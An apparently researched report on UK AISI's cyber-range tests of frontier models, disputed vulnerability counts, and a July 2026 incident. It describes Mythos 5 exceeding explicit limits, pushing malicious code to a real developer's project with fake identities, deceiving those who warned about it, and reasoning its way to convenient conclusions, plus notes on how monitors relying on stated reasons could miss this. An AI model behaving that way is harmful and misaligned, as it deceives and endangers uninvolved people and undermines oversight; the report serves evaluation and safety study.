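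The objection rules out using the April result as evidence that Mythos Preview could break into a well-run bank or ministry, but it has limits. It doesn't affect comparisons between models, since Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview attacked the same undefended network. It also gives no reassurance to an organisation that has no one watching its own network. And because the models had no reason to avoid raising alarms, their behaviour on The Last Ones doesn't show whether they could have been quieter.

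AISI largely accepted this. It wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and that it would build ranges with stronger protection, monitoring and a live response to attacks. By December it had added the stronger protection and part of the monitoring.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on cyber-security, reviewed the design.

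Unlike The Last Ones, the hardened range has no attack route planted by its designers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the corporate, management and research parts of the company have separate systems for controlling accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the machines run security software. The model has to gain administrative control of the research part. It starts with a network connection but no login details, and is given only the objective.

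AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | never | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

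An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, within the budget AISI had allowed Mythos Preview in April. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's chief executive, wrote that the Institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

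The small number of attempts is less of a problem here than it was in the spring. Wilson's formula puts the lower bound on the true success rate at 76% for 12 successes in 12 attempts and 74% for 11 in 11. Both bounds are above the top of the interval for Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on a much easier network. The uncertainty about Zero Energy comes instead from the test conditions.

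The most important of these was an error in the settings of the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems directly, without first taking over the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". The test was meant to include getting in from outside, but it mostly measured what a model can do once inside, as The Last Ones does.

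Several other conditions also made the attack easier than it might have been:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system monitored the network or responded to the attack.
- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they did not work well on simulated machines.
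- The machines lacked the most recent security updates. Their software dated from before September 2026.

Some of Zero Energy's differences from a real company could have made it either easier or harder to attack. It was small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now use outside cloud services to manage accounts. It also had no real users to make mistakes and no old, neglected systems. The NCSC noted that it may have been more secure than many companies' networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

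AISI argues that the results understate what the models can do, because the models worked without human help and might have done better with better supporting software or a larger budget. For the first time on any of its ranges, AISI saw models respond to an unfamiliar defence by forming a hypothesis about how it worked, designing an experiment to test it, and building or repairing the tools they needed. This behaviour matters more than the completion rate, because on a network with no planted route a model can't succeed just by recognising a weakness the designers left for it.

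The Zero Energy results address part of the objection to the April test, because the Astra models reliably got through strong protective settings and automatic security software. The results do not address the part about human defenders, and Irregular's separate tests give a reason for caution there. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on challenges that involve avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra succeeded completely on Zero Energy where Sol had failed completely. The skills that improved so much between the two models apparently did not include avoiding detection, which a model would need against a live security team.

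Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy as a hardened network. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy was less secure than its designers had intended, because some Windows protections were off and the router was misconfigured.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, interpreted the result similarly. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. But he said the result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, and advised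 organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet disconnected, clearly as a precaution against models attacking real targets. In the summer, Muncaster (2026) had reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models had attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network from one another more strictly and to start models from one position outside the network and one inside. It also plans to test other companies' models.

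## Flaws in real software and what the Institute verified

Mythos Preview drew attention mainly for the claim that it had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities in software people use. AISI's April tests could neither confirm nor refute this, because the flaws in its tasks and networks had been planted deliberately. The evidence on the claim comes from other sources, and much of it from organisations that work with Anthropic or compete with it.

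### What AISI wrote, and what it has tested since

The AI Security Institute wrote in April that the model could "discover and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously". It was describing controlled tests in which it had told the model to attack and given it network access. Some of the capture-the-flag tasks involve vulnerability research, so the model had to find weaknesses itself, but it could assume that these tasks contained weaknesses. A widely used program can have millions of lines of code, most of them sound, and other people have usually searched them already.

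AISI did not report checking any of the flaws that Anthropic had counted. It said only that it would track how well AI-driven searches work on real systems. Kendall's statement that AISI had verified Anthropic's claims can therefore be true of the model's general skill at attacking systems, but not of the thousands of flaws.

AISI's list of blog posts as of late October 2026 includes no such check either. Zero Energy, the range from December, had no planted attack route, but it was a simulated network. AISI's published results on it are for OpenAI's models.

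The Institute took part in two exercises on real systems in the summer. One was a month of weekly hackathons in which nine government organisations used AI models to scan their own published code, with help from the Institute and the NCSC. The scans produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each excluding staff time, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Some of the weaknesses were already known and under control. Others were new and serious, including one that let a stranger run commands on a government build server by posting a specially written comment. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses.

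In the other exercise, AISI's staff spent two weeks attacking a copy of its own research platform. They gave the models an ordinary researcher's access and asked them to reach other people's data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a way to do this in five linked steps, for under £150 in tokens. The weaknesses were mistakes in how AISI had set up its platform, not flaws in software that others use.

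Neither account identifies the model behind each finding, so neither is evidence about Mythos Preview in particular. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also concluded, citing AISI's research, that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well when people organise the work properly. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview was far better than every other model at finding flaws.

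### Anthropic's counts

When Anthropic made the claim in April, people had reviewed only a small part of the model's findings. According to Schneier and Lie, the company reported 198 reviews by security contractors, who agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The small number of reviews was a main complaint in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*.

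If Anthropic had picked the 198 at random, they would have been enough to estimate the true rate of agreement, which Wilson's formula would put between 84% and 93%. But outsiders didn't know how Anthropic had picked them or how often the model raised false alarms, which was a bigger problem than the sample size.

On 22 May Anthropic published fuller counts from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

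| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, reviewed by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) |
| Found to be real and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those reviewed) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the reviewing, and Anthropic did the rest. If the unreviewed flaws are real and serious as often as the reviewed ones, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 that are both. The rate may well be lower among the unreviewed flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported a warning from Echo, a software security company, that the reviewed flaws were unlikely to be a random selection. But the claim of "thousands" would hold even if the remaining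 4,450 were real and serious only a third as often, since the total would still be slightly over 2,000.

The model's severity ratings are less reliable. Of the flaws it rated high or critical that proved real, about 69% kept a rating in that range. This isn't quite the same measure as April's 89%, but the difference suggests the first 198 were better than average.

Help Net Security also reported on 27 flaws listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The model had rated eight of them critical, but outside scorers and the software's maintainers kept that rating for only one. The model also rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running automated jobs, as critical, while the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. An attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password to exploit it. Such requirements depend on how people run the software and are hard to see in the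 code.

The low number of patches also made people suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic had already explained the low number in its May update. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. A few had asked the company to slow down.

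This explanation is reasonable, and an unpatched flaw can be real. But the explanation also makes the company's two-week average for a patch look optimistic. With only 75 of 530 flaws patched, that average presumably leaves out the rest.

### Reports from software makers

The most favourable report came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus had found 22, 14 of them high-severity, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). Mozilla had not disclosed how severe the 271 were, and it may have searched harder the second time. Epoch AI reported that Mozilla judged the model as good as an elite human researcher but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

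By contrast, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, and raised several false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several other AI tools had already scanned it, so there may have been little left to find. Even so, one might expect a far better model to find more of what those tools had missed.

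False alarms varied just as much. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with a mixture of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the reports were false alarms, though the rate fell after the company gave the models more information about its systems, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number and severity of findings also differed by up to 30% between runs.

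Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Tenable all took part in Project Glasswing, which came with usage credits from Anthropic, and several of them sell security products. Their reports are good evidence that the flaws exist, since a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own software, but weaker evidence that finding them depended on the model.

Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty with public records. Across 21 well-known organisations, the number of newly recorded high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but so could a sudden rise in spending on searches with any good model. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very capable at finding flaws, but so were earlier models, and that its clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws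 mattered. Maintainers later lowered some of the severity ratings, so the praise for its judgment is hard to accept without reservation.

### Comparisons with other models

A fair comparison gives several models the same flaws to find and the same limits. The security company XBOW came closest to this. It sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a customer's live website with permission, and Anthropic invited it to test Mythos Preview before release. XBOW ran versions of open-source web applications that still had flaws people had previously found. The model could take 80 actions, such as running a script, and passed only if it produced a working attack.

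*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the website's source code. These are relative figures, so if Opus 4.6 had missed 20 flaws in 100, a 42% reduction would mean Mythos Preview missed about 12. The flaws were already known, so the models may have read about some of them in training. XBOW's staff also tried Mythos Preview on current open-source software and within a week had "quite a few" new flaws to report, though Ziegler gave no number.

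Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller. It was no longer the best model on XBOW's benchmarks once XBOW allowed for cost, because a cheaper model could work for longer on the same budget. Ziegler also found its judgment mixed. It correctly judged whether borderline commands were safe to run on a customer's site 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. XBOW has an interest in concluding that models need a system like its own around them. But it published results that were awkward for the company that had invited it, which makes the favourable ones easier to believe.

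Aisle, another security company, argued that the model hardly mattered. It isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models, with some explanation of what the code did. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, according to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the price of Mythos Preview. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked it out fully.

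Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities* objected that Aisle had already done the hardest part. They compared the models' task to picking a needle out of a single straw instead of a haystack. Aisle's follow-up supports this objection. When six of the models were given the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, they reported in 12 of the 18 attempts a flaw that was no longer there.

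An error rate like that makes it impractical to search a whole program. If a program has 10,000 functions and one of them is flawed, a model that wrongly flags even a tenth of the sound ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms, making the real flaw hard to find.

Fort accepted that the test did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. He argued that a well-designed system can choose which code to examine and filter out the mistakes, so that cheap models can do much of the work in between. Aisle sells such a system and says it has found more than 180 confirmed flaws with various companies' models. That record supports his argument better than the eight-model test does, because those searches began with whole programs, but it doesn't show that the small models in the test could have done the same.

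### Turning known flaws into attacks

The evidence is much stronger for writing exploits. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw, but not whether it can find the flaw.

*ExploitBench*, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A program checks how far each attack gets, up to running any code the attacker chooses, which is roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got that far on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same software around it, though one did twice with its own special software.

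*ExploitGym*, from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other research institutions, is broader. It has 898 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers. With two hours per flaw and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can lead to this kind of attack, so 157 is about a quarter of what was possible. In 69 further cases Mythos Preview took over the target through a different flaw from the one it had been given, so the test unintentionally measured a little discovery of flaws as well.

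Anthropic supported the development of both *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* and ran the Claude models itself. Its researchers also contributed to *ExploitGym*, alongside others from OpenAI and Google. Lee and Brumley checked the *ExploitBench* results and transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's involvement is a reason for some caution, but favourable conditions are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference on tasks that academics designed.

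The results also agree with Anthropic's own Firefox test, with its 181 successes against two. That test was easier than it sounds, because Anthropic had removed the browser's outer layer of protection and every attempt began from a known crash. *ExploitBench* kept V8's internal protection switched on. The lead did not last long. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had a reported score of 100% on *ExploitBench*.

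### Who has confirmed what

AISI has confirmed that Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws in targets made for testing without help, and can link them into an attack on a weakly defended network, but it has not publicly confirmed any of the zero-days.

Other people have confirmed many of the flaws. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the ones that Anthropic described in April, Mozilla fixed its 271, and outside reviewers judged more than 1,000 of the open-source flaws to be real and serious. The model did much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits in tests that outsiders designed but Anthropic ran.

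Several parts of the claim still rest only on Anthropic's word. Outsiders had not reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 possible flaws in the May counts. Anthropic itself calculated the total of more than 10,000 serious flaws at partner companies, and few of the partners have published details that would let anyone check it. Outsiders also cannot check the statement that the model found nearly all of the April flaws without human steering, because only Anthropic has the records of those searches.

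## The July 2026 tests of Mythos 5 that affected real people

In late July 2026 AISI was testing Mythos 5, a later model in the same family as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to invited organisations. During the test, the model tried to attack software developers who were not involved in it. AISI disclosed this on 4 August in its *Incident Report*. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an inquiry into the model's behaviour.

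### The runs of 25 to 28 July

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. In 122 runs across the two ranges, it asked seven models to retrieve a flag from the simulated network. It had switched off the filters that block hacking requests and connected the models to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes internet access as standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time.

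In 10 of the 122 runs, a model went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the number of runs is a better guide to how often this happened because many of the actions belonged to one long attack.

The other five models, which AISI did not name, had 44 runs between them and no incidents. That is about nine runs each, too few to rule out that any of them would cause incidents. A model that caused an incident in 20% of its runs would still have none in nine runs about 13% of the time.

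The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods, which failed. It then guessed that the target network used software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into it, was a real developer with no connection to the test.

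The model submitted a change containing malicious code. This was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its target through software the target gets from someone else. The model also created fake identities to vouch for the code and pressed the maintainer to approve it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the code an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and then tried to put it back. The maintainer never approved the change.

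AISI had not seen a model try to deceive real people in this way before, and nobody had told Mythos 5 to do it. In other runs, Mythos 5 put a fake payment page online and tried to log in to a real developer's account. In its run, GPT-5.6 Sol exposed attack tools to the public internet in an attempt to reach the simulated target, but the attempt failed because of a technical detail, iTnews reported.

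One copy of Mythos 5 left public messages offering to work with other copies on the same task, and left accounts for them to reuse. Later copies found and used these, so the nine runs were not fully independent, and 21% may overstate how often the model would start such an attack without help.

### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes and found the malicious submission. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind and contacted the people affected. It found no evidence of resulting harm.

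Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". That fairly describes the hour after the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests live, and the alert came from its general security system. XenoSpectrum reports that the most serious run ended when the model reached its token limit, which would mean that AISI did not cut that attack short.

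Outsiders also did a lot to prevent harm. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer rejected it. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI also had a warning. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised AISI's report as thorough, but asked why AISI was running internet-connected tests four days later without better controls. AISI said it had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

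Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own on 30 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that a mistake by an outside testing company had connected the models to the internet in those incidents, whereas AISI had connected them deliberately.

This incident is hard to see as a stunt to advertise how powerful the model was, because AISI does not sell models and its report described AISI's own failures in detail. Some commentators suspected such incidents of being stunts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

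### The flawed instructions

AISI's setup of the task was partly to blame. In some runs, the intended solution passed through a part of the network that the written instructions put off limits, so a model that obeyed them could not succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part anyway in seven of its ten runs with these instructions. AISI counted these runs separately from the ten with actions against outsiders. Attacking that part of the network harmed nobody and was what the designers had intended, but the model did not know this and ignored an explicit limit.

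The error does not explain every attack, because in some runs Mythos 5 attacked outsiders despite having correct instructions. The task was also very hard, and AISI had not told the models what they were forbidden to do on the internet. It had not thought such instructions necessary for models that their developers had trained to behave well.

People differed over where to place responsibility for the episode. Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", while Narayan spoke of "deliberate, deceptive actions" by the models. AISI's account partly supports both views. An evaluator that connects a hacking model to the internet and leaves it unwatched for days is responsible for what follows. But most of the 122 runs had the same internet access and stayed within bounds, so the model's behaviour also needs explaining.

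### Did the model know the people were real?

The October inquiries concerned *alignment*, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. A model that attacks someone despite evidence that the person is real has a more serious fault than one that does so by mistake, with good reason to think the person is fictional.

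Mythos 5's written reasoning from July is inconsistent about whether the situation was real. Obsolete reported that the model wrote at one point, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine." But it also called the developers "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited a summary of the run that ended when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then let the model continue from there. Another AI model made up realistic results for the commands Mythos 5 issued. In separate trials, they gave Mythos 5 the same edited summary and asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

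The researchers first removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and outside the task. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25.

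These replays were harder on the model than a real task in one respect, because the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model's notes contradicted each other. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits usually come in the original instructions, not in a summary. But these differences don't explain the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did, because it had the same notes in both cases.

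Other models also showed the gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the rest.

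The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion that lets it finish the task shapes how it treats the evidence. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project suggested the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 34% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which is circular because it assumes that attacking the project was the intended solution.

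Two further results support their conclusion. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. As the attack went on, it also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though new evidence in 18 of 25 replays suggested the maintainer was real.

The study has weaknesses. An Anthropic model, Opus 5, judged which conclusion the new evidence supported and classified the models' answers throughout. A model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour. The researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks and so favoured convenient conclusions, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to check this.

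According to XenoSpectrum's comparison of the two inquiries, Mythos 5 attacked less often when it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once it had begun an attack. This may help explain why the clarifications had so little effect in AISI's replays, which began with the attack already under way. A warning may therefore work better at the start of a run than later.

### Whether newer models have improved

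Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new scenarios, all simulated. They gave each model a hacking task with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reasons it wrote down when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
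|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

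A low score does not always mean restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected or met practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have scored higher if it could have continued.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. This is consistent with the reasons those models gave for holding back, which were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

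AISI is not convinced, because the newer models were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently when it detects none. Comparing only the runs in which no model mentioned a test would help, but it would not rule this out, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

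Other tests suggest that the improvement is real but smaller than the table implies. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver an attack in only 1 of 300 runs in the new scenarios, but it often continued the attack in AISI's replays of the July incident. In a separate assessment by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked in either of AISI's experiments, and AISI thinks that awareness of being tested may partly explain this.

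GPT-6 Astra's score of 32%, by contrast, could be too high. In 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if they had seemed real. But in July Mythos 5 had also written that its targets were simulated, when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

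### AISI's changes and its offer to other countries

After the incident AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing at the end of September, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced, after making three changes with support from the NCSC:

- Staff must now justify internet access for a test, where previously it was the default on cyber ranges.
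- New monitoring watches tests as they run and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its limits, and they check that the intended solution works.

AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. It gave METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon method, access to the July transcripts for an independent review.

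The new monitoring will have to catch attacks even when the model's motivated reasoning makes them look legitimate. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason. The alert that exposed the July attack came from network traffic, which the model's explanations could not affect. Monitoring that checks a model's actions should therefore be more dependable than monitoring that relies on its stated reasons.

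Tighter controls also make the tests less realistic, since a real attacker can use the internet. The models that solved Zero Energy in December did so without internet access. AISI now has to choose between measuring everything a model can do and protecting people outside the test.

Any country that adopts AISI's methods will face the same choice. The July incident shows that, besides the hacking tasks, it would need secure machines, live monitoring and staff who can stop a test at any hour. If those safeguards fail, the people affected may live in another country, because GitHub projects have contributors all over the world. That risk could make a partner government more cautious about running such tests itself.

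OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models attacking real targets, so the incident doesn't show that AISI is unusually careless. AISI published a 35-page technical report within about a week. Other evaluators can use it to avoid the same mistakes, so AISI's experience with the incident may now be among the more useful things it can share.

AISI's inquiry would be harder for another country to copy, because Järviniemi and colleagues needed the models' full written reasoning, which developers do not normally show to customers, and versions with the hacking filters switched off. Anthropic cooperated closely on the inquiry the same autumn that it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing.

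## What British ministers said and proposed

Ministers offered AISI's expertise to other countries in April 2026, three months before the Mythos 5 incident. In the weeks before the offer, they described AISI's results on Mythos Preview several times, in increasingly broad terms.

### Narayan's announcement and the letter to businesses

Narayan, the AI minister, spoke first, on about 11 April, two days before AISI published its results. According to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, he said AISI had found Mythos Preview to be the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber" and the first to complete AISI's cyber range. He later added that the range simulated a "corporate network".

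The addition mattered because AISI had two ranges, and Mythos Preview had not completed the industrial one, Cooling Tower. With that correction, both of Narayan's claims match the results published on 13 April. The public could not learn until then that the model had finished 3 of its 10 attempts and that nobody had been defending the network. By that time, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the NCSC were reportedly planning a meeting about the model.

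Narayan also said that the government had "taken action based on our findings". Its most public action came on 15 April, when Kendall and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They said AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before, and that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously.

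In their letter, Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, follow the NCSC's advice, join its free warning service, and obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as up-to-date software and strong passwords. They acknowledged that officials already recommended the same precautions against ordinary attacks.

This advice fits AISI's evidence quite well, because the model had beaten a small, weakly defended network, the kind that basic precautions make safer. It fits Anthropic's claims about zero-day vulnerabilities less well, because a company can't install an update that doesn't exist yet. Good access controls can still limit how far an intruder gets.

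A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation. It said AISI had noted that the model was "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones at exploiting vulnerabilities, but it also called the result a clear escalation. AISI had used neither "incrementally" nor the ministers' word, "substantially", in its April post. It had called the model "a step up", with continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks, which fits Ofcom's word, and significant improvement on simulated attacks, which fits the ministers' word.

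### Jarvis at CYBERUK

On 22 April Jarvis spoke in Glasgow at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber-security conference. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) said that "in testing" the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities on its own across major operating systems. He did not say that the tests and the number were Anthropic's. Anthropic's count also covered other kinds of software. He soon added that AISI had "tested Mythos", so a listener could easily have concluded that a British institute had found or confirmed the flaws.

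Jarvis also announced measures that were not in his letter with Kendall. He promised £90 million for cyber resilience, partly to help small and medium-sized businesses, and a Cyber Resilience Pledge that would open in the summer. Large organisations that signed it would commit to making security a board responsibility and requiring their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials certification. The government would publish the signatories' names.

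Jarvis's most ambitious proposal was for AI companies to build a national cyber-defence system with the government. It would find and repair weaknesses in critical networks faster than people can. He said Britain could not protect these networks just by buying finished products.

He gave no budget or timetable for the system. When an MP asked how the government would choose the companies, Narayan (2026) replied in *Cybersecurity*, a written answer of 29 April, that it was still considering "a range of options". Narayan (2026) had listed the letter, the £90 million and the pledge the day before, in another answer with the same title, as evidence that Britain was preparing for AI-enabled attacks.

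*Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) reported that the security industry liked the government's response on the whole, though the details of the defence project remained unclear. Vickers also reported that AISI had access to Mythos Preview but British high-street banks and other businesses did not, a gap the ministers had not mentioned. The government was still in talks with Anthropic about it. Some large companies were asking the security firm NCC Group whether it could reproduce something like the model's abilities so they could test their own systems.

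### What Kendall proposed on 28 April

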